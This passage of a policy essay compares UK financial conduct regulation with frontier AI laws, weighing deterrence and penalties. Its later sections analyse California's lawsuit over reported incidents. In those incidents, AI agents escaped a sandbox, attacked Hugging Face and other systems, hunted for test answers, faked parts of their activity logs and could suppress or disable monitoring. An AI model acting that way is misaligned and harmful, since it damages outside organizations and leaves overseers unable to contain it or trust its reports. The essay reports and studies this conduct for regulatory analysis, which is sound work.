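Some prices changed. St. James's Place, Britain's largest wealth manager, announced in October 2023 that it would drop exit charges on most new pensions and investment bonds, a change widely attributed to the Duty. In July 2023 the FCA reported that nine large savings providers had passed on only 28% of recent interest rate rises to their instant-access accounts, and it told the firms paying the lowest rates to justify them under the Duty. Rates on these accounts rose over the following months, but politicians and competitors were also pressing the providers.

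The clearest case is GAP insurance, which covers the difference between what a car insurer pays for a written-off car and what the owner paid or still owes. Insurers paid out only 6% of GAP premiums in claims, and some paid up to 70% in commission, according to data they had to give the FCA. In early 2024, insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to stop selling the product, and several later resumed sales on better terms. However, the FCA had introduced the data requirement and the fair value rules for insurance in 2021, before the Duty, so the improvement wasn't due to the Duty alone.

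The FCA's own list of results has the same problem, because the FCA attributes the items to the Duty "or rules that work alongside it". The largest example is a review of how insurers valued vehicles, from which about 270,000 motorists should receive £200 million, or roughly £740 each.

The FCA also can't yet show a trend across the whole market. It tracks consumers' experience partly through a large survey, but its *Helping consumers navigate their financial lives* explains that the regulator has reset the baselines and can't report changes for the first year of its current strategy. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the Duty, because the Duty applied to the whole retail market at once and left no similar group of firms for comparison.

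### Familiar weaknesses

Some firms still have trouble measuring outcomes. In 2026 the FCA examined board reports and other information from 56 firms, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty*. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports that some of these firms had not clearly defined a good or poor outcome, and that operational figures such as the number of completed reviews were only weakly related to what happened to customers. The FSA had made nearly the same criticism in 2008.

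A separate review looked at how firms manage their products. CMS's *FCA Review* notes that some firms relied too heavily on complaints, though customers may not complain about harm they haven't noticed. Firms also often couldn't show that their changes had helped anyone.

Enforcement has been slow to start. The FCA opened its first investigation under the Duty in August 2024 and had 11 open by July 2026. Three of these concerned how firms handle home and travel insurance claims, and one concerned whether a travel insurer "hollowed out" a policy by removing features. The FCA's July account of its investigations mentioned no completed case, so firms did not yet have a penalty decision showing where the limits were.

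The FCA has used supervision much more. It has commissioned about 30 skilled-person reviews that refer to the Duty, and it has persuaded firms to accept restrictions without a formal investigation. One fund manager that couldn't show it was giving customers fair value agreed to stop taking new investors and to stop charging fees to its existing funds. It later went into liquidation. Supervisors can act quickly this way, but other firms learn little from these agreements about what the Duty requires, as with the Australian undertakings.

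Firms therefore study the regulator's other publications. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026) reports that the FCA says its examples don't create new requirements. *Consumer Duty centre stage*, by the law firm Linklaters, nevertheless describes the FCA's enforcement newsletter as especially valuable guidance because the Duty leaves firms so much discretion.

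### Simplifying the Duty

The FCA has been trying to reduce the burden since 2025, when it dropped its expectation that each board appoint a "champion" for the Duty. In June 2026 it proposed larger changes. *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026) acknowledges that firms were applying the Duty more widely and intensively than the FCA had intended, especially in wholesale markets and where several companies help to make and sell one product. Black's compliance paradox would predict this caution.

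The proposals would exclude customers outside the UK and explain when companies can rely on one another's work. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA CP26/23 Consumer Duty* adds that they would confirm that firms need not police others in the chain and remove the requirement for a separate board report. The FCA expects to make final rules in early 2027. Barnett Waddingham's *Consumer Duty consultation* notes that the paper runs to more than 275 pages, so it has taken a lot of detail to explain the limited obligations of some firms.

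Dropping the separate board report seems reasonable if directors see the same evidence elsewhere. It would be a mistake if firms stopped collecting the evidence, because collecting it is one of the Duty's main advantages over Treating Customers Fairly.

### The principle or the detail?

Treating Customers Fairly and the Consumer Duty are each based on a single sentence. Both also list outcomes, and the regulator publishes examples of good and poor practice for both. They differ mainly in what accompanies that sentence.

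| | Treating Customers Fairly | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Six, in a policy paper | Four, in binding rules |
| Price | No separate outcome | Firms must assess whether it is fair value |
| Evidence | Management information, with deadlines in 2008 | Continuous monitoring and a yearly board report |
| Guidance | Speeches, case studies and progress reports | A formal guide of more than 100 pages, plus reviews and examples |

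Specific requirements probably produced most of the improvements so far. Principle 6 alone changed little between 2001 and 2006, and firms changed their practices only when the FSA set deadlines and began to cite the principle in penalty decisions. The Competition Commission needed specific rules to stop the worst sales of payment protection insurance. The FCA could act on GAP insurance because firms had to report how much they paid out.

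But the details worked because they focused on customer outcomes. Treating Customers Fairly also produced many indicators, targets and colored spreadsheets, but much of this detail recorded what firms were already doing. A fair-value assessment compares what customers pay with what they get, so it is harder to complete without noticing a bad product. The principle still matters because it gives the regulator grounds to object when a firm's figures look good but its customers are worse off.

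This conclusion is tentative because the FCA also has more data and experience than the FSA had, and the Duty has not yet been tested by a scandal as large, or as profitable for firms, as payment protection insurance.

### Measuring harm that rarely happens

Regulators can learn from consumer outcomes because there are so many of them. If a phone insurer receives 15,000 claims a year and its refusal rate falls from 40% to 35%, the change is far too large to be chance, and the company can see it within a year. The FCA is interested in developing shared measures with the government and Parliament to help decide how much consumer harm to tolerate, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes consumer duty updates*.

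Catastrophic harm from AI doesn't provide this kind of evidence. Suppose a government let each frontier developer create at most a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. By a standard statistical rule, if an event hasn't happened in some number of independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about three divided by that number. Confirming that the developers met the limit would therefore take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. With six developers, that is 500 years, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant even though the models change every few months.

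An AI regulator has to rely on indirect measures instead, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards, how quickly the developer fixes the weaknesses they find, and how many near misses it reports. These are worth tracking, but nobody can check them against a record of catastrophes to see which ones predict danger. A developer could improve on all of them without becoming safer, just as British firms raised their satisfaction scores without treating customers more fairly. The FSA could at least discover its mistake by looking at what had happened to customers, and the banks could then pay them back.

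## When is the threat of a penalty credible?

Compensation cannot undo a catastrophe, so penalties have to deter AI developers from committing a breach by making them expect to lose more than they would gain.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. A firm that cares only about money obeys the law if

*p × S > G*

where *p* is the probability that it will pay a penalty, *S* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what it gains from the breach. If skipping a test saves $2 million and the fine is $10 million, the firm will run the test only if it expects a better than one in five chance of paying. But somebody has to notice the breach, decide to sue and then win. If each step has a 50% chance, *p* is only 12.5%, and the firm skips the test.

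### What vagueness does to the calculation

In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that an uncertain standard has two opposing effects on firms. A firm that falls short may escape a penalty, which weakens its reason to comply. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance that a court will rule against the firm, so a firm with a lot to lose may do more than the law was meant to require.

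In an example with invented figures, a company has a duty to test a model "adequately", four weeks of testing would be enough, and each week costs $5 million.

| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Chance of a penalty | Expected total cost with a $100 million penalty | Expected total cost with a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | 60% | $70 million | $10.6 million |
| 4 | $20 million | 30% | $50 million | $20.3 million |
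| 6 | $30 million | 10% | $40 million | $30.1 million |
| 8 | $40 million | 5% | $45 million | $40.05 million |

Six weeks is the cheapest of these options for a firm facing the large penalty, and two weeks is the cheapest for a firm facing the small one. A clear, reliably enforced four-week rule would bring the first firm back from six weeks to four, but the second would still choose two.

Firms also differ in how likely they think a penalty is. A firm that expects to argue its way out of one might put each probability at a fifth of the figure in the table. Even with a $100 million penalty, it would then test for only two weeks, because its expected cost would be $22 million, against $26 million for four weeks. A vague duty can therefore burden careful firms while barely affecting those that most need to change.

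Vagueness also affects the size of the penalty and the gain from a breach. An enforcer will probably seek a smaller penalty for an arguable breach than for an obvious one, and the firm can tell its customers that it made an honest mistake. The gain may be smaller too, because a firm can cut a test short instead of skipping it.

Guidance and a due diligence defense can both reduce over-caution, as Black suggests. With the defense, firms that act in bad faith still face the full penalty, provided the regulator can identify them.

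### Does certainty matter more than severity?

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it, so a government could save money by hiring fewer investigators and raising fines. Real offenders don't seem to respond this way. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, summarizes research on deterrence in general and concludes that the likelihood of punishment matters most, then its speed, then its severity.

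The evidence on companies is much weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of laws, punishments and regulatory policies. Of the 25 average effects it calculated, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Punishment alone had no consistent effect. Combinations of different measures had a consistent but small effect, with a correlation of about 0.1 for both individuals and companies.

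*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, likewise found a consistent effect only for combinations of strategies. Among single strategies, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Regulatory policy includes inspections, which make detection more likely, so this finding gives some support to the view that the certainty of a penalty deters more than its severity. The support is indirect because the category also includes an agency's resources and deregulation.

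John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested the deterrence model on Australian nursing homes in 1991 and found that managers' estimates of the likely penalties did little to explain which homes complied. In *How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij writes that corporate offenders often don't know how certain or severe punishment is, which may be one reason for this finding. Van Rooij adds that learning that punishment is rare may encourage them to break the law.

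Frontier developers are probably better informed, because there are few of them and their lawyers follow every case. The first few enforcement decisions could therefore greatly raise or lower their expectations of a penalty.

### The maximum penalties

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties under SB 53 according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York's penalty limits come from the text the New York State Senate printed, and Illinois's come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the European figures.

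| Law | Maximum fine | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Covered employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Independent audits from 2028 |
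| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Orders to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

California and New York both started with higher penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. PYMNTS reports that New York's original act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus injunctions.

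The current penalty sections in California and New York don't mention injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). But New York's act preserves remedies under other laws, and the state's Attorney General has long been able to seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law. California's Attorney General can use the state's unfair competition law, as the office has in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

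### Is it worth waiting a week?

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $962 million a week. Its framework requires an outside test before each release, which would delay a new model by one week. The company expects the delay to cost it 1% of that week's revenue, about $9.6 million, because some customers will choose a competitor. How likely must a penalty for skipping the test be to make waiting cheaper?

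| Penalty | Size | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| One first violation in each of the three states | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| One violation under SB 53's earlier limit | $10 million | 96% |
| One later violation under New York's original act | $30 million | 32% |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.5 billion | 0.64% |

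On their own, the state fines are far too small to deter this developer, even if the Attorney General wins every case, and too small to make it over-cautious. The European fine could outweigh the gain even if the developer thought it had a 99% chance of escaping it.

The calculation assumes that the company is neutral about risk, considers only this release, and would pay the maximum fine soon after the breach. It also treats lost revenue as lost profit, which overstates the company's gain from skipping the test, and assumes that customers who leave during the week never make those purchases later.

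The European result depends heavily on the stakes and the size of the fine imposed. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, $150 million, the probability needed to deter the company would rise to 6.4%. If the delay lasted a month and cost 10% of that month's revenue, the company would gain about $417 million by breaking its promise. The maximum fine would then deter it only if the chance of paying exceeded 28%, and the smaller fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain. A race to release the leading model could produce stakes of this size.

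Four other things could change the calculation:

- **Multiple violations.** Ten violations of SB 53 would cost up to $10 million, enough to outweigh the week's delay if the state were almost certain to win. With a one in ten chance of winning, it would take 97 violations. SB 53's penalty section doesn't explain whether releasing an untested model for 30 days is one violation or 30. New York's higher fines for later violations would reach $10 million after four.
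- **Injunctions.** If the new model brought in half of the company's revenue, a court order to withdraw it for a week would cost about $481 million. A 2% chance of such an order would be enough to deter the breach.
- **Reputation.** Simpson and colleagues suggest that the damage to a company's reputation may be what deters it, more than the prosecution itself. If bad publicity after a proven breach cost 0.1% of annual revenue, or $50 million, the probability needed under SB 53 would fall to 19%.
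- **Customers' demands.** A bank or hospital could require the developer to follow its framework and cancel the contract if it didn't. But other customers may want the newest model as soon as possible, which increases the gain from skipping the test.

Reputation and customers' demands enforce a precise promise better than a vague one, because outsiders can more easily recognize a breach of the precise one.

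An enforcer can also take away the gain from a violation, as the FSA did with Citigroup's profit from the bond trades. The penalty sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide no similar power, and it would be hard to calculate how much a developer earned by releasing a model one week early.

### What has the EU enforced so far?

The European AI Office began by sending model providers formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found the office very cooperative before then. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date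 as September 1.

The office also had more serious incidents to consider. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If so, the office was relying on OpenAI to disclose its own failure.

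In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

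Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine against either company.

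The Commission could lose a case over these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their use. If the EU's Court of Justice accepted the companies' interpretation, similar incidents would carry no risk of a fine under the Act, however high the maximum.

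Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its first formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. But the requests have already made it harder for a developer to assume that nobody will ask about its testing. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer, even if the underlying breach is hard to prove.

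### Will the state laws survive?

An American developer must also consider whether a state law will still be in force when a case ends. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that offered several ways to challenge laws like the RAISE Act, including through the Federal Trade Commission, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Fisher Phillips says the order also authorized federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration believed would hinder innovation.

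An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to block it. But the possibility that either will happen still weakens deterrence. If a developer expects a 10% chance of paying a penalty and then learns there is a 40% chance that the law will be overridden or blocked first, the chance of paying drops to 6%.

The threat could affect enforcers more than developers, since the fines are already low. A state that sues under its AI law may have to defend the law as well as prove the breach, which would strain a small team. It may also hesitate to sue a company that other states want to attract. General business laws are probably safer to sue under, because they don't single out AI and states have enforced them for decades.

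## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI show about these conditions?

California sued OpenAI under general business law on November 16, 2026, over an incident that the state's AI law did not require the company to report. The dispute is at an early stage, but it provides some evidence on each of the conditions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its experimental models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, to measure this accurately, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents running on the models left that environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack,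 which lasted about two and a half days. They seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

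### Why OpenAI did not have to tell the state

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, as saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

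The attack caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, so only the law's provision on models that deceive their developers could have applied. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading is questionable. The exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking. METR found in an independent report that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could have argued that this was reportable deception, though it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials did not take that view, and it is hard to blame a company for reading the law as the responsible agency does.

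The Carnegie guide describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policies. By that standard, the threshold is a serious flaw, because the state had no right to a report on one of the most informative accidents yet. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his stricter earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said this, and nobody can check how officials would have applied a bill that never became law. The earlier bill would also have required annual outside audits.

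### From questions to a lawsuit

Other states acted before California. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, which had joined the coalition, announced its own subpoena three weeks later in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

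California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later. By comparison, ASIC filed its first lawsuit over fees for no service more than three years after announcing its investigation.

Bonta had already cleared OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company in 2025, after it signed a binding agreement with him. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Probably no other state enforcer has had as much influence over a frontier developer before anything went wrong.

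### Why use older laws?

The title page of the complaint, which the California Attorney General's Office filed in San Francisco Superior Court, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The nuisance provision dates from 1872 and lets public authorities act against a continuing interference with rights that a whole community shares. The Unfair Competition Law developed from a statute of the 1930s and bans business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent".

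SB 53 could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, which can include those that break another law. The state could try to prove that OpenAI broke its safety framework and treat that as an unlawful practice. A separate case under SB 53 also remains possible, since Bonta said on December 7 that his office was monitoring compliance with that law.

To win under SB 53's framework duty, California would have to find a promise in OpenAI's published framework that covered this testing. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its "internal policies", but these may be separate documents from the framework. The older Unfair Competition Law avoids this problem because the state can call a practice unfair regardless of what the company promised, and courts often weigh the harm the practice causes against its benefits. California has in effect turned to the kind of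 general principle that SB 53 lacks.

OpenAI's public statements are also easier to challenge under the Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53's good-faith exception does not apply. A statement can be "fraudulent" under that law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. Congress would also find it harder to displace an old consumer law than a new law that singles out AI.

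The state wants the court to order the defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to end the alleged practices and nuisance, pay restitution, and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was so high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. If the OpenAI case depends on what the company told its customers, the number of customers could affect the penalty more than the number of escaped agents.

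### What OpenAI has admitted

No court has ruled on any of the claims. The table separates the state's allegations from OpenAI's statements. Those statements come from OpenAI's August report, the complaint's account of what OpenAI told investigators, and OpenAI's reply in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

| Issue | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
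|---|---|---|
| The attack | It was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks | Experimental models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems; OpenAI learned of this from Hugging Face |
| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents | It acknowledged the total to the Attorney General's office |
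| Internal policies | OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak | It takes misalignment (models acting against their instructions or goals) seriously and has strengthened its safeguards |
| The investigation | OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, and supplied public information, blog posts and redacted messages | It has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to do so |

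OpenAI also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the allegations about its policies or its cooperation with investigators.

The total of 80 incidents doesn't show how dangerous they were. In December, Bonta referred to 79 incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face and described them as involving lost control of models or access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That description could cover both an agent that visits a forbidden website and one that attacks a hospital. The state does list some serious examples, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information.

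### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against a year earlier. It was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

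This would turn part of a broad duty into something closer to a rule. It fits the Hugging Face attack well but some other incidents less well. The proposed definition covers only harm to outsiders, for example, but agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. A duty to monitor would also give the state little information unless developers had to report what they found.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the proposal might protect OpenAI from competitors with less money for monitoring, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. His concern about competition would be stronger if the state extended the rules to companies below SB 53's revenue threshold.

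The request came ten days before the legislature finished its work for the year. In September, Newsom signed the bills on AI auditors and independent verification organizations, two of the four California bills that OpenAI had endorsed. Neither requires developers to monitor models during training, and the California Senate describes the verification framework as voluntary.

On December 7, California senators introduced a package of AI bills. One of them, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Bonta is sponsoring, would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can spend on AI that builds more capable successors. Developers would publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify. The package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). California may therefore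 move from broad duties to numerical limits within a year of SB 53 taking effect. Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to learn from practice before writing rules, but in California much of the learning came from an accident and a lawsuit.

### Shared meaning

OpenAI and the emergency office seem to have agreed on what SB 53's reporting duty required. But their shared reading didn't protect the public, because it left the state without a report, as can happen in an interpretive community.

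California and OpenAI disagree about broader terms. OpenAI had told the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, and the state says the control was inadequate. The gap between 27 disclosed incidents and more than 80 could mean that OpenAI hid the others, or that nobody had settled which incidents a company should disclose. The answer depends on details the state says OpenAI has withheld.

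But a clearer standard might not have prevented the attack. If OpenAI broke its own policies, as the state alleges, it presumably knew what they meant. And if its staff did not notice that agents had escaped, they had no reason to ask whether the escape was acceptable.

### Trust and dialogue

The 2025 agreement gave Bonta and OpenAI a basis for trust, but within about a year Bonta sued the company. He had said that his office was "engaged with this incident since the start", so the two sides were talking before he sued. The complaint suggests that the talks went badly once investigators wanted documents.

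It is hard to tell whether OpenAI lost the state's trust by cooperating poorly or became guarded because it expected a lawsuit. Forty-seven days is also a short time to produce and review a large company's records. A judge who sees the correspondence can assess the charge of stonewalling much better than anyone can from the complaint.

The lawsuit also gives other developers a reason to worry about being candid. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyers might therefore advise publishing less. But Bonta also treats OpenAI's safety assurances as deceptive, so a company also takes a risk if it praises its safeguards while staying quiet about its failures.

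The two sides had no routine conversation before the test. In one, a supervisor could have asked why OpenAI was confident that the environment would contain models whose safety filters the company had removed. The internal safety committee was in a position to ask, but nothing made public so far shows whether it did. One case can't prove that a supervisor would have spotted the problem, especially since OpenAI's own engineers did not.

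### Information and expertise

The lawsuit's strongest evidence is about how regulators get information. California learned of the attack from public announcements. It learned of more than 50 incidents only because its investigators, backed by legal powers, asked directly. Neither the reporting duty nor OpenAI's voluntary reports had revealed those incidents.

Outside investigators could not supply the missing information. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine only events from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failures. Their report helps explain what the agents did, but a court will also need to know what managers knew and when, which the researchers had agreed not to examine.

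Even the attack on Hugging Face came to light partly because the company had good security. If the agents had attacked a small business that didn't notice, the public might have heard much later or not at all. Companies with no announced incidents may therefore still have had some.

On expertise, the complaint shows that California can quickly assemble a serious legal team. It lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, which equals the number of positions proposed for all of the department's work on SB 53. They may not all work on the case full time, but a second lawsuit of this size would strain the department.

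The state has not yet had to show much technical skill, because the accident revealed the problem and OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had already published detailed accounts of it. Judging a test environment before anything escapes from it is much harder. Under Becker's bill, the emergency office would have to review limits on computing power every quarter, although the governor's last budget proposal gave it only two positions for SB 53.

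### Can the state prove its case?

The claim about misleading statements is probably the easiest to prove. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, the state can compare that promise with monitoring records from the weeks before the attack. It would need to show only that OpenAI provided much less oversight than it had described, not exactly how much oversight is enough.

To show that the testing itself was unfair, California will have to establish what a competent developer would have done at the time. Calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" after it happened invites the objection about hindsight, but the state can point to signs that OpenAI had some warning, as Wyndham did after its first breach. There was irregular activity in May, and in April a researcher at Anthropic challenged a model to leave an isolated system, which it did before going further than asked. If every major lab had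 the same problem, the danger would be more foreseeable, though OpenAI's precautions might also look normal.

Public nuisance is the most uncertain claim. The attack harmed one company and exposed five datasets, but the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. That may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The lead paint was already in people's houses, however, and much of the harm from future escapes may never occur.

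If California wins, the judge will have to write an order that OpenAI can follow. An order that required only "adequate safeguards" would raise the same problem of vagueness that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and the state could ask the judge to require specific versions of these measures. A settlement could also require them, though it would leave the meaning of "unfair" unresolved for other developers.

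### Will it deter other developers?

OpenAI changed its behavior before Bonta announced his formal investigation and California sued. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security, and said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

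Fear of legal action might have contributed to the slowdown, since 15 states had already demanded answers. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, it had just suffered a highly visible failure, and its staff may have been alarmed. The slowdown suggests that a scandal can change a company's behavior quickly. It provides little evidence about whether a $2,500 penalty, or even a $1 million one, would have made OpenAI more careful in June.

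The lawsuit should at least make developers expect questions about their testing. A court order that restricted experiments, or took away the profits from them, would worry developers far more than the fines. But the threat depends on somebody finding out. A developer whose agents escape without causing noticeable damage may have no duty to tell California, and the developer's lawyers now know that an admission could become evidence.
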